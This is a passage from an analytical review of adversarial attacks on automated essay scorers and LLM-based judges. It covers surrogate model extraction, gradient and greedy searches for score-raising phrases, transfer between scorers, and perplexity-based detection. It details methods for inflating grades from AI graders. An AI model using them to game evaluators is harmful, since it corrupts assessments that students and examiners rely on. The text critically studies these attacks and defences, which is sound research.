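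*Phrase-Level Adversarial Training for Mitigating Bias in Neural Network-based Automatic Essay Scoring* (Philip and Tashu, 2024) has the best figures. Its program picks important sentences in an essay, blanks out a phrase in each and has a language model fill the gap. A second model then filters out replacements that seem typical of a different grade. The table shows a BERT scorer's QWK on four ASAP questions when the program replaced about 30% of each chosen sentence and the altered essays made up a third of the test.

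| ASAP question | Original essays only | With altered essays in the test | After training on altered essays too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

These results are weaker evidence about cheating than they seem. The program does not try to raise an essay's grade, and QWK can drop because grades are too low as well as too high. No human regraded the altered essays, so the researchers had to assume that each still deserved its original grade. On three of the four questions, the retrained scorer also did better on the test with altered essays than the original scorer did on clean ones, so it may just have learned to recognise the rewriting program's style.

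Developers also have to choose which attacks to train against. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), a study of programs that rank search results or rate text for training language models, notes that such training typically targets specific attacks, although many kinds exist. A scorer trained to mark down copied essays may still overrate a memorised template.

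### The cost of searching blind

Someone can test a copied essay with two queries because they already suspect that length pays. Searching with no idea of what the scorer rewards is far more expensive. Suppose an essay has 300 words and the attacker has a list of 10,000 possible replacements. To find the best single change, they must try every word at every position:

10,000 × 300 = 3,000,000 queries

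At Score It Now's old price of $10 an essay, trying every one-word replacement in a single essay would cost $30 million. Even with free scoring at one essay a second, it would take about five weeks. The best replacement would rarely be enough to change a rounded grade. Trying every pair of replacements would take about 4.5 trillion queries, and an exam candidate can submit an essay for scoring only once.

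An attacker can avoid the trillions of queries by making one change at a time and keeping the best, but each new change can still take 3 million. Adding words only at the end leaves 10,000 options per word, and a shortlist like the one for the speaking test cuts that to 100. However, Raina, Gales and Knill scored every option on answers from 200 speakers to find a phrase that would work for everyone. Their six-word phrase took about 6 × 100 × 200 = 120,000 scored answers, more than a student with a practice tool could collect.

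A language model can make the search less random by proposing whole rewrites. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports an attempted attack on PAI Judge, a closed Alibaba Cloud service that scores written answers. A small language model repeatedly rewrote a flawed answer, using the returned scores as a guide and keeping the answer's errors. In the one case described, this search alone did not reliably inflate the scores. Adding long padding to the rewritten answer sometimes raised them, but erratically. In one set of results, the overall score was about 1 out of 10 at two of the lengths tried and about 8 at 2,000 characters. PAI Judge is not an essay scorer, and this search did not use prompt injection, another weakness of graders based on language models.

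A surrogate gets round the expense, because an attacker can query it millions of times for little more than the cost of the computing.

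## How is a surrogate scorer built and searched for weaknesses?

An attacker can train a surrogate scorer on graded essays or download one that someone else has trained. They can then query it easily and privately on their own computer, and it returns unrounded grades, which reveal small gains. Most importantly, the attacker can compute the surrogate's gradients. This makes it possible to run white-box attacks on the copy, as Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues point out in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019).

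Another reason to use a surrogate is that anyone can repeat the experiment on the same scorer if researchers publish it with its training essays. Vendors update their own scorers, so the grades that BABEL's essays got from the 2014 version of e-rater may be a poor guide to how the next version would grade them.

### The five steps

1. Collect essays and a grade for each.
2. Train a scorer on most of them and hold back the rest.
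3. Check on the held-back essays whether it grades well enough to be useful.
4. Search for changes that raise its grades, and test the best ones on essays that played no part in the search.
5. Try the survivors on the target.

Step 4 uses fresh essays because a search through thousands of phrases will always find some that happen to work on the essays used in the search. For the same reason, Raina and colleagues searched with 20% of their source passages and kept the other 80% for testing.

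### Whose grades should the surrogate learn?

The easiest grades to get are those that human readers gave, which come free with ASAP and PERSUADE. Let s(x) be the surrogate's grade for essay x and, as before, h(x) the human grade and f(x) the target's. Training then looks for the weights that

minimise (1/n) Σ (s(xᵢ) − h(xᵢ))²

where n is the number of essays. Alternatively, the attacker can send essays to the target and train on the grades that come back:

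minimise (1/n) Σ (s(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ))²

The two formulas differ only in what counts as a right answer. In the second, the target's score counts as right even when it is a mistake. If the target gives a 5 to well-spelled nonsense, the surrogate learns to do the same, provided the attacker included some nonsense among the queries.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that copying a target from its answers was practical. They attacked image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. Their attacker saw only the category the target chose, with no probabilities, and worked as follows:

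1. Collect a few suitable pictures, such as ten of each handwritten digit.
2. Choose a type of network that suits images.
3. Send every new picture to the target and record its answer.
4. Train the surrogate on all the answers so far.
5. Make a new picture from each existing one by adding λ × sign(gradient), which makes every pixel slightly lighter or darker, whichever raises the surrogate's output for the category the target gave. (The step size λ was 0.1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.)
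6. Go back to step 3.

The new pictures lie in the directions in which the surrogate's output changes most, so the target's outputs for them are especially informative. When the researchers queried the target with random noise instead, the surrogate failed to learn. Each round doubles the collection, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after six rounds.

The first target was a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind. Papernot and colleagues had supplied its training images but could not see the model. It classified about 95% of ordinary digits correctly. A surrogate that started from 150 public images was 81% accurate, and one that started from 100 digits the researchers drew themselves was 67% accurate. Even so, the target misclassified 84% of the altered digits made with the first surrogate and 79% of those made with the second. Using simpler surrogates trained on only 800 answers each,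 the researchers then fooled classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google with 96% and 89% of their altered digits.

A coaching company could afford 800 queries to an essay scorer. Step 5 is a bigger obstacle because an essay can't be made 10% lighter the way an image can, so an attacker has to query the target with real or rewritten essays.

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, took this approach with translation services. They collected German translations of about 4.5 million ordinary English sentences from Google, Bing and Systran, and trained a network to imitate each service. They estimate that collecting the translations could cost as little as $10. The imitations scored within 0.6 points of the originals on BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

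Attacks found on a network trained on public human translations worked on Google 8.8% of the time, about half as often as attacks found on the network trained to imitate Google. This supports training a surrogate on the target's own answers, although each grade provides much less information than a translated sentence, and practice essays cost far more than translation queries.

Unlabelled data can reduce the number of queries needed to train a surrogate. Jagielski and colleagues trained one on photographs of house numbers. With 250 answers from the target, it agreed with the target on 79% of test photographs. When it also learned from the rest of the collection, unlabelled, agreement rose to 96%. Public essays could serve as the unlabelled data for an essay scorer, but the gain might be smaller because the method relied partly on image processing.

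A vendor can try to make its system harder to copy by altering the outputs. Wallace and colleagues had their own translation system return good but slightly different translations, chosen to mislead an imitator's training. This reduced the share of attacks that transferred from the copy to the original from 38% to between 27% and 32.5%, but it also lowered translation quality somewhat. This defense is harder to justify for essay scoring, since a deliberately altered grade would be unfair to an honest student.

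### Why agreement with human readers is not enough

A surrogate trained on human grades resembles the target only indirectly, because the vendor also trained the target on human grades. Jagielski and colleagues separate two goals for a copy. Accuracy is how often it gives the right answer, and fidelity is how often it gives the target's answer. For essays, if the human grade counts as right:

accuracy = the share of essays with s(x) = h(x)

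fidelity = the share of essays with s(x) = f(x)

If the target and the surrogate each match the human grade on 80% of essays, they could agree with each other on anywhere from 60% of essays, if their mistakes fall on different essays, to 100%, if they make the same mistakes. If each matches the human grade on 60%, which is close to the best exact agreement Texas reported, they might agree with each other on as few as 20%.

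A surrogate whose grades closely match the target's on ordinary essays may still not help an attacker. Suppose the good essays in a sample are both long and rich in rare words, and the surrogate learns to reward length while the target rewards rare words. The two give ordinary essays nearly the same grades, but pasting an essay in twice raises only the surrogate's grade.

Jagielski and colleagues measured a similar effect with small pictures of clothing. They repeatedly trained networks on one target's answers, varying only the randomness in training. The networks agreed on about 93% of ordinary test pictures but on only 65% to 74% of adversarial ones. An attacker should therefore measure fidelity on altered essays too, which requires querying the target. A hundred queries would be enough to estimate a fidelity of 80% to within about 8 points. A researcher with no access to the target can't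 measure fidelity.

The evidence is mixed on whether a more accurate surrogate makes a better attack tool. Papernot and colleagues saw no strong link between accuracy and success on the target, because one of their less accurate traffic-sign surrogates did as well as the others or better. But across their nine digit surrogates of different designs, accuracy ranged from 69% to 83% and success rates from 43% to 76%, with a correlation of about 0.88. The correlation is still about 0.81 without the best of the nine, which had the same design as the target.

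That result also suggests that knowing the target's design helps. Papernot and colleagues thought the choice of design mattered little, though they saw a clear drop when they removed the layers specialised for images. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) notes that an attacker can often do without knowing the target's design, but that earlier researchers found this knowledge raised fidelity.

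### Using gradients to choose words

Let e be the list of numbers that stands for a word in a neural scorer, and g the gradient of the grade with respect to the numbers at one position in the essay. If another word takes that position, the grade changes by approximately

(e_new − e_old) · g

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. Suppose each list has only two numbers and g is (0.1, 0.4). A word that differs from the old one by (1, 1) should raise the grade by 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. One that differs by (2, −1) should lower it by 0.2.

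One gradient calculation gives g for every position. For a 300-word essay and 10,000 possible words, the attacker can estimate the effect of all 3 million single-word replacements by multiplication, without running the scorer on each one.

The estimates are rough because the formula assumes the score changes linearly near the current essay, and swapping a word is a large change. Wallace and colleagues, who used this method on their imitation translators, therefore ran the 50 most promising words at each position through the network and kept the best. For the 300-word essay, that would take 15,000 runs per change. They report that checking at least ten words was critical for strong results. They averaged the gradients over a batch of texts to find a phrase that works on any text.

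The words the search selects may make no sense in the essay. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* also describes a search in which a language model proposes words that fit the context. This method doesn't need gradients, and it suits an attacker who expects a person to read the essay.

### Building a phrase one word at a time

Raina and colleagues used the word-by-word search that had worked on the speaking test, known as a greedy search. In symbols:

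next word = the w that maximises the average of s(x + δ + w)

where δ is the phrase so far. With a 10,000-word vocabulary, a five-word phrase takes 50,000 trials instead of the 10²⁰ needed to test every possible phrase. Raina and colleagues averaged over 40 summaries in one of their experiments. At that rate, the five-word search would need 2 million scores, which is practical only on a surrogate.

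The greedy search can miss two words that help only as a pair, because neither looks useful alone. Still, a gradient-guided search did less well when Raina and colleagues tried it for the same task.

### Finding the words that carry the grade

An attacker can also work out which words the surrogate relies on before deciding what to change. The method that Singla and colleagues used to divide a score among an essay's words is called integrated gradients. It starts from a blank input b, moves gradually to the real essay x, and adds up how much each word contributes along the way:

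contribution of word i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂s(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 (blank) to 1 (the full essay). The contributions add up to the grade if a blank essay scores zero.

Knowing how much each word contributed to the score made the tests more powerful. In one neural scorer, deleting the 40% of words that contributed least changed scores by less than 1%. When Kabra and colleagues deleted a similar number of words without this information, from essays graded by the same kind of scorer, the scores dropped by 20%.

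*Beyond Agreement* (2024) notes that the method credits words separately, so it can miss qualities such as cohesion that depend on how words work together. This may explain why Singla and colleagues' BERT scorer appeared to give much of the credit to punctuation and to markers that the software adds around the text. The method also can't run directly on closed models such as GPT-4, because it needs access to the model's gradients.

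### Choosing what to try on the target

A change that raises one surrogate's grade may exploit a quirk of that surrogate, so some attackers use several. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) treats an altered sentence as promising only if it fools at least half of the surrogates. In one example, changing a single word in a gloomy sentence about a company fooled two of three surrogates and then three other models, all of which had been 90% confident that the original was negative. One of these models was barely fooled, calling the new version positive with only 50.2% confidence.

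An attacker can give some surrogates more weight than others. In *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try many weightings of their surrogates, use them to estimate how likely each altered text is to fool other models, and keep the top candidates. They report clearly better results than earlier methods on four datasets and two commercial services.

### Hybrid attacks

If the target returns scores, the attacker can use the surrogate to generate changes and keep those that move the target's score the right way. *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy* (Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto, 2022) applies this method to image classifiers. The program takes a small step in the direction of the surrogate's gradient, keeps it if the target's score moves the right way, and otherwise tries the opposite direction. When gradients stop helping, it tries random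 directions, chosen only from those that affect the surrogate's output.

With one surrogate, the attack fooled a well-known image network on 99.9% of pictures and needed a median of six queries. Without the random directions, it succeeded on 59%. A harder target took a median of 18 queries.

A student with a practice tool could do something similar by using a surrogate to rank possible changes and submitting only the top few for real grading. But Lord and colleagues' targets returned detailed scores for every category, while practice tools usually give only rounded grades. An exam candidate can't use a hybrid attack on the exam itself because they submit only once. Lord and colleagues take no position on whether a real attacker would have both a surrogate and the target's detailed scores.

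### Kanopka and Lang's experiment

Kanopka and Lang built a surrogate essay scorer in 2019 and searched it for words that change grades. They used 1,800 ASAP essays by tenth-graders on whether libraries should remove books that people find offensive. Using only one essay question kept the grading scale consistent and, they argued, imitated the position of an attacker with limited data.

Kanopka and Lang's scorer was a convolutional network, which slides filters of different widths along the text and keeps each filter's strongest response. The widths ran from 3 words to 500, to capture anything from a phrase to a whole essay. At first the network memorised its training essays and graded only about 55% of new ones correctly. The researchers then made it smaller, randomly switched off half of the filter responses during training and stopped the training early. The final version gave the same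 grade as the human reader on 86.7% of test essays.

Kanopka and Lang compared this figure with e-rater's 50% to 58% and judged it good enough. Human agreement on the same question is a better comparison, and it makes the figure look suspiciously high. In the 2012 vendor trial, two human readers gave these essays the same grade only about three quarters of the time. A machine can beat that slightly, but the surrogate's lead of about ten points is surprising on so small a sample. They don't say how they divided the essays, so a reader can't rule out that the test essays influenced the training.

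It is also unclear which grades the network learned. Kanopka and Lang give the scale as 1 to 6, but their tables stop at 4, which they treat as the highest grade. ASAP's readers gave each of these essays two grades, one from 1 to 6 for the writing overall and one from 1 to 4 for language conventions, so the network may have learned the language conventions grades. The readers agreed with each other to a similar degree on both.

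The program finds influential words by searching for anchors. An anchor is a small set of words such that the scorer gives the same grade to most versions of the essay that keep them. The program tests this by blanking out other words. Each word can be kept or blanked out, so an essay of W words has 2^W versions. At 350 words, about the average for this question, that is roughly 10¹⁰⁵.

The program used shortcuts and tested only a tiny fraction of these versions, but it still processed only about ten essays a day, so all 1,800 would have taken six months. Kanopka and Lang first searched for anchors that fixed the grade in 95% of versions and found none in 20 essays. They lowered the threshold to 70%, and the next search found "perhaps", which kept an essay's grade at 4 in 91% of versions. They list three more anchors: "freedom", at 74%, and two sets of four words, at 80% each.

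They then added one word at a time to all the essays, using the two single-word anchors and four words similar to "perhaps". The table shows the average change in grade when they inserted each word at a random place.

| Word inserted | Essays graded 1 | Graded 2 | Graded 3 | Graded 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| freedom (anchor) | +0.14 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.67 |
| perhaps (anchor) | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.51 |
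| maybe | +0.10 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.42 |
| probably | +0.11 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.65 |
| arguably | +0.12 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.67 |
| indeed | +0.12 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.51 |

The top-graded essays lost about half a point or more, and most of the others barely changed. Replacing a word had much the same effect as inserting one, while adding a word at the end did almost nothing. The anchors had no clear advantage. "Perhaps" helped the weakest essays less than any other word, and "arguably" was almost as effective as "freedom". Part of the pattern is unavoidable because scores can't fall below 1 or rise above 4. The top group was also small, probably 43 essays, judging by the fractions in the averages.

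Shuffling all the words had a stronger effect. Every essay graded 4 dropped to a 3, but 47% of those graded 1 and 20% of those graded 2 gained a point. A student could hardly use this, because any human reader would notice.

Only the last test favours anchors. Kanopka and Lang picked "sensitive" essays, whose grades had already risen when "perhaps" or "freedom" was put in. They then replaced each word in turn with a chosen word, changing only one word at a time, and averaged the change in grade. On two sensitive essays, "freedom" raised the grade by an average of 0.341. If every change was a gain of one point, the grade rose at about one position in three. "Perhaps" raised it by an average of 0.110, "the" by 0.093 and "maybe" by 0.030. On two control essays, no word had any effect.

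Kanopka and Lang conclude that attacks based on anchors generally beat similar attacks that aren't. Two essays are too few to show this, especially since the researchers chose them because the anchors had already worked on them. "The" did almost as well as "perhaps", so some of the gain may have come from removing a harmful word, as they acknowledge. The results show that one word can change this scorer's grade, but the effect depends on the essay and on where the word goes. Without access to the scorer, a candidate can't predict whether a word will work in their essay or where to put it.

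Singla and colleagues' work on the same library question gives reason to doubt that these anchors would work on other scorers. The word "shelves" is in one of the four-word anchors that held an essay at a 4 in Kanopka and Lang's network, but it was among the words that counted most against an essay in one of Singla and colleagues' networks, which was also trained on ASAP essays. Kanopka and Lang left testing their words on another scorer to future work.

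## When does an attack found on a surrogate work on another scorer?

An attacker wants a higher mark from the proprietary scorer, so a surrogate's value depends on transfer, which is how often an attack found on one scorer also succeeds on another.

### Measuring transfer

The usual measure is the transfer rate. A researcher takes the altered essays that gained at least one point on the surrogate and counts how many also gained at least one on the target:

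transfer rate = essays that gain on both ÷ essays that gain on the surrogate

Suppose 100 essays gain a point on the surrogate and 40 of them also gain one on the target (all figures in this example are invented). The rate is 40%, but the surrogate may deserve little of the credit. A fair test needs four controls:

1. The target also scores the unaltered essays, so that only gains count.
2. The researcher makes random edits of the same size. If the attack adds five chosen words, five random words go into the same essays. If 15 of the 100 gain a point that way, the search explains only about 25 of the 40.
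3. People regrade the altered essays, to check that the essays haven't simply improved.
4. The target plays no part in the search. A researcher who tries 20 phrases on the target and reports the best one has searched the target as well as the surrogate.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026), a study of models that link pictures and text, applies the fourth control strictly, so its attacker never sees the target's design, weights, gradients or outputs. Few studies apply all four controls.

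Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, trained a twin for each of their text classifiers, with the same design and data but different random starting weights, and used the transfer rate between twins as a baseline for that design. Even within one family of networks, only about 40% to 45% of attacks on news articles transferred, so a rate of 40% between two unrelated scorers would be high.

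### Two linear scorers

A pair of weighted sums shows why some attacks transfer and others don't. The weights here are invented.

| Feature | Weight in the surrogate | Weight in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Length, in hundreds of words | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Adverbs, as a percentage of all words | 0.2 | 0 |
| Spelling errors per 100 words | −0.3 | −0.4 |

A student who adds 200 words of filler while keeping the other two features the same gains 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 points on the surrogate and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 on the target. A student who raises the share of adverbs by five percentage points also gains 1.0 on the surrogate, but nothing on the target. The attacker can't tell from the surrogate alone which change will also raise the target's score.

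Human readers nearly everywhere tend to give longer essays higher grades, so two scorers trained on different essays will both learn to reward length. The adverb weight might come from one sample in which the better writers happened to use more adverbs, so another scorer may not share it.

Correcting two spelling errors per 100 words would raise the score by 0.6 points on the surrogate and 0.8 on the target. This change also transfers well, but it is proofreading rather than an attack.

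### Gradient alignment

For a weighted sum, the gradient is simply the list of weights. In a neural network the gradient differs from essay to essay, but the same comparison works at any one essay. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the result for attacks that increase a classifier's error. In terms of grades, let g_s be the surrogate's gradient and g_t the target's. If the attacker makes a small change of size ε in the direction that raises the surrogate's grade fastest, the target's grade changes by about

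ε × |g_t| × cos θ

where |g_t| is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients:

cos θ = (g_s · g_t) / (|g_s| × |g_t|)

An attacker with full access to the target would gain ε × |g_t|. The cosine is therefore the share of that gain the attacker keeps when using the surrogate. At 1 the surrogate works as well as full access, at 0 the attack has no effect, and below 0 it lowers the grade.

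For the two linear scorers, cos θ = 0.42 / (0.616 × 0.721) = 0.94. The adverb trick failed completely despite this very high cosine, because the cosine describes a change to all three features in proportion to the surrogate's weights, and changing only the adverbs moves the essay in a different direction. The cosine also depends on the units, and falls to 0.83 if length is measured in single words instead of hundreds, although neither scorer has changed.

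Demontis and colleagues tested their account on handwritten digits and Android malware. When the surrogate's and target's gradients were better aligned, the attacks found on the two models were more alike, and more of the white-box damage carried over. In the digit experiment, the two models learned from separate sets of 5,900 images, and a surrogate trained on a fifth as many did about as well. This result is encouraging for an attacker who has a few thousand public essays but none of the vendor's.

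They also found that simpler surrogates usually worked better. A complex model's output can change abruptly between similar inputs, so a search tends to end on a peak that exists only in that model. A simpler version of the same kind of model has smoother output, so its peaks are more likely to match the target's. The |g_t| in the formula also matters, because a target that reacts strongly to small changes is easier to fool whatever the surrogate. Nobody can calculate the cosine for a closed scorer, because that requires the target's gradient.

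The formula holds only for small changes. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared five image networks trained on the same photographs. The cosines between different networks were close to 0, which should have ruled out transfer. But when the researchers made larger changes, 61% to 95% of the pictures altered to fool one network also fooled another, while random noise was much less effective. For one photograph, they mapped how much the picture could be changed before each network stopped recognising it, and the limits nearly coincided. The shared training photographs are a likely reason, though the study did not vary the training data to check.

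Making an image network give any wrong label was much easier than making it give a chosen one. When an attack aimed at a particular wrong label, a second network gave that label at most 4% of the time. An attack on an essay scorer also needs a particular kind of error, because it has to raise the grade. But the success rate for essays is probably higher than 4%, because a grade can only go up or down, whereas the image networks had 1,000 labels to choose from.

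Attacks transferred much better when they were developed on several surrogates. When Liu and colleagues searched for pictures that fooled four networks at once, a fifth network gave the chosen wrong label 11% to 46% of the time. The advantage persists with much newer models. In *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), image attacks on leading multimodal models succeeded about 81% of the time with three surrogates and as little as 60% with fewer.

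### Text, tokens and training data

On text, Yuan and colleagues measured transfer between 63 classifiers, using news articles and film reviews in which they replaced words with synonyms. They changed one aspect of the surrogate at a time and compared the result with the twin baseline. For one of their two attack methods, on the news articles, the transfer rate fell by:

- 29 percentage points when the surrogate split text into different units (characters, fragments of words or whole words)
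- 20 points when it was a different type of network
- 9 points when it started from different lists of numbers for the words
- 7 points when it had a different number of layers

With the second attack method, the order was the same but the losses were only 1 to 3 points, so the loss from a poorly matched surrogate depends heavily on the attack method.

Attacks found on BERT and its relatives fooled LSTMs, an older type of network, 36% of the time, but attacks found on LSTMs fooled the BERT family only 19% of the time. Yuan and colleagues think this is because BERT models spread their attention over more words, so changing a few words has less effect on their output. An attacker who expects a modern target would therefore do better with a modern surrogate. This is consistent with the advice to keep surrogates simple, which came from comparing simple and complex versions of the same kind of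 model.

A few changes fooled all 63 classifiers. In one news item, two synonym swaps were enough. Such swaps probably exploit a pattern that every classifier learned from the shared training articles.

An attack can transfer between models trained on different data. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), phrases found on an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative cut the accuracy of an LSTM trained on a different collection of film reviews by 18% to 34%. They also cut a BERT classifier's accuracy by 14% to 51%.

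*Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) is closer to essay scoring because its attack raises a numerical rating, in this case of how well a piece of computer code matches a search request. Across the pairs of rating programs, attacks found on one program raised the other's rating in over 95% of cases, and larger gains on the surrogate generally meant larger gains on the target. Attacks transferred even when the two programs split text into different units. The 95% figure counts any increase, even one too small to change a rounded grade.

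### A linear surrogate for Portuguese essays

Silveira and colleagues ran the most direct test on essays. In the Brazilian exam format they used, an essay gets five grades, each from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, for a total of up to 1,000. Their surrogate was the linear model with 72 text features. For four of the five grades, its largest weights were on the shares of adverbs, adjectives, nouns and verbs.

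The researchers assumed that students would rely on adverbs and adjectives, so they wrote three texts with adverbs, three with adjectives and three with both. In each set, one text was a short list of these words, one pasted that list into four paragraphs, and one repeated a sentence full of them 40 times. None of the texts answered an essay question. Brazilian schools usually pass students at 6 or 7 out of 10, so they counted 600 points as a success.

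They then submitted the texts to three targets: a BERT scorer, a scorer built on Microsoft's Phi-3 language model, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which they simply asked to grade them. Each cell gives the scores for adverbs, adjectives and both, in that order.

| Text | Linear surrogate | BERT | Phi-3 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | 800, 800, 800 | 360, 360, 400 | 80, 240, 160 | 560, 640, 520 |
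| List in four paragraphs | 800, 800, 800 | 440, 440, 480 | 400, 440, 400 | 400, 400, 280 |
| Sentence pasted 40 times | 1,000, 920, 1,000 | 640, 640, 680 | 320, 240, 240 | 160, 0, 40 |

All nine texts fooled the surrogate. Three of them reached 600 on BERT, one on Gemini and none on Phi-3. These are transfer rates of 33%, 11% and 0%, though nine texts are too few for the percentages to be reliable. BERT gave its highest scores to the longest texts, as the surrogate did. The surrogate was a poor guide to Gemini, which did the reverse and marked down repetition so heavily that two texts with full marks from the surrogate got 160 and 40.

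The experiment had no control comparable to random edits, such as a plain sentence pasted 40 times. Perhaps the adverbs and adjectives had no effect, and BERT gave higher scores only because the essays were longer. Ravindran and Choi's result with doubled essays makes that plausible.

A tenth text did better. Silveira and colleagues had noticed that the fifth grade, for the essay's conclusion, was often zero. So they wrote something that sounded like a conclusion, with plenty of adjectives and adverbs, and pasted it into seven paragraphs. BERT gave it 800, which is about the most that scorer ever gives. Phi-3 gave it 560 and Gemini 160. (Gemini gave 440 when it received only one of the seven paragraphs.)

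This is weak evidence for transfer, because the researchers had already seen the targets' scores when they wrote the text. The linear surrogate also gave the text 0 for its conclusion, so a search on the surrogate would have missed the part that made it work on BERT. The useful information came from the targets' feedback and some knowledge of what the exam asks for.

None of the scorers agreed closely with human graders. Across the five grades, QWK was 0.22 to 0.47 for the surrogate, 0.23 to 0.53 for the BERT scorers, 0.29 to 0.61 for Phi-3 and 0.35 to 0.41 for Gemini, all well below the Texas scorer's. Silveira and colleagues suggest that the neural scorers may rely on simple features, since they did little better than a linear model. The table's scores support this for BERT but not for Gemini. A commercial scorer with much higher agreement could differ from all three.

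### The surrogate's favourite phrase may be the wrong one

In *Fooling Automatic Short Answer Grading Systems* (2020), Filighera, Steuer and Rensing looked for phrases that make a grader accept wrong answers to science questions. They trained ten copies of a BERT grader that differed only in their random starting weights. They used one copy's gradients to search for short phrases that a student could put in front of any answer, then tried them on a second copy.

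They also tested whether phrases work on unfamiliar questions, searching for them with 1,227 wrong answers about electricity and then trying them on a separate collection covering other sciences. On questions from the grader's training data, it accepted 12.4% of wrong answers without a phrase and 21.3% with the best one. On new questions, the figures were 27.4% and 37.5%. An attacker can therefore search for phrases using answers unlike those in the exam, at least when they have the model itself.

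The test on the second copy is the one that concerns surrogates. The table shows how many of 368 wrong answers to new questions each copy accepted. (The phrases themselves don't matter here.)

| Phrase | Surrogate copy | Target copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 101 | 100 |
| A | 138 | 97 |
| B | 134 | 79 |
| C | 121 | 115 |
| D | 135 | 184 |

Filighera and colleagues highlight phrase D, which led the target to accept half of the wrong answers. A student who put it in front of every answer could pass a test with a 50% pass mark without getting anything right. They add that many of the wrong answers accepted this way showed at least a vague familiarity with the topic, so the phrase would not work on pure nonsense.

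But they singled out phrase D because of its results on the target. An attacker who had only the surrogate would have picked phrase A, which did slightly worse on the target than using no phrase. Phrase B, the surrogate's other top performer on familiar questions, did much worse than using no phrase. Without the first row, the 97 and the 79 would look like successful attacks.

Filighera and colleagues' results show that some phrases that work on a surrogate will also work on a similar target, but the attacker needs a few tries to find out which. That makes the attack practical for a coaching firm but not for a single candidate, who doesn't get those tries. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that transfer nullifies the defence of keeping a grader's model or data secret. The two copies had the same design and the same training answers, which is as favourable as a transfer test gets,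 and the surrogate's first choice still failed.

### From a small language model to larger ones

Raina and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between language models of different sizes and designs. Their surrogate was FlanT5-xl, which has 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and their targets were Llama 2, Mistral and the much larger GPT-3.5. The models rated machine-written news summaries and replies in conversations, mostly on scales from 1 to 5. The greedy search found a four-word phrase for each task. The table gives the average score for overall quality with and without the phrase.

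| Model | Replies, before | Replies, after | Summaries, before | Summaries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-xl (surrogate) | 2.93 | 4.63 | 3.73 | 4.74 |
| Llama 2 | 2.32 | 3.09 | 3.74 | 4.44 |
| Mistral | 1.57 | 1.61 | 1.92 | 1.83 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.57 | 2.36 | 3.76 | 3.52 |

The phrases raised scores substantially on the surrogate. On Llama 2, they produced 45% of that increase for replies and about 70% for summaries. They had almost no effect on the scores Mistral gave and lowered the scores GPT-3.5 gave.

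The results for replies were better than the table suggests, because shorter phrases sometimes transferred better. The first three words of the phrase for replies raised GPT-3.5's average score from 2.57 to 3.61, and the fourth word undid the gain. Raina and colleagues suspect that longer phrases start to fit quirks of the surrogate. An attacker could not have known when to stop, because the surrogate's score kept rising with each word.

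Transfer also depended on what the model had to judge. Another phrase targeted continuity, meaning how well a reply follows from the conversation, and its first word alone raised Mistral's average from 2.01 to 3.30. A phrase targeting the factual consistency of summaries raised the surrogate's average from 3.88 to 4.35 but left Llama 2's at about 2.4. Raina and colleagues suggest that a broad judgment such as overall quality may be harder to manipulate. If so, a scorer that grades narrow traits separately could be more exposed than one that gives a single holistic grade.

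The averages for overall quality don't support their claim that the phrases make the larger models return maximum scores regardless of the text. Llama 2's average for replies never rose above 3.4. But the ranking did change with the four-word phrase. An altered reply came first or nearly first among six, because the other five kept their low scores. That would help a candidate more in a competition for a few places than in an exam with a fixed pass mark.

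The texts were not essays, and four words make up a much larger share of a short reply than of a 300-word essay. The study also has no results for random phrases. The attack phrases were mostly words of praise, so it is unclear whether any flattering words would have worked as well.

The same search achieved little when the researchers ran it directly on UniEval, a model trained specifically to rate summaries. The overall score UniEval gave fell from 0.80 to 0.73 on a scale of 0 to 1, and only its fluency score rose, from 0.74 to 0.77. Trained scorers aren't always this resistant, as the six-word phrase on the speaking test showed.

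Attacks on pictures seem to transfer more reliably from small to large models. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) slightly changed the figures in scientific papers to raise AI reviewers' scores. Changes found on small models also raised the scores from models three to five times as large, but by roughly a quarter less than they raised the scores from other small models.

### Detecting a transferred phrase

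Raina and colleagues tried to detect their phrases with perplexity, as Singla and colleagues had done with altered essays. They used a version of Mistral to calculate

−(1/n) × log P(text)

where n is the length of the text and P is the probability the model assigns to it, and flagged texts above a threshold. The best F1 scores ranged from about 0.7 to 0.82, which they call fairly effective.

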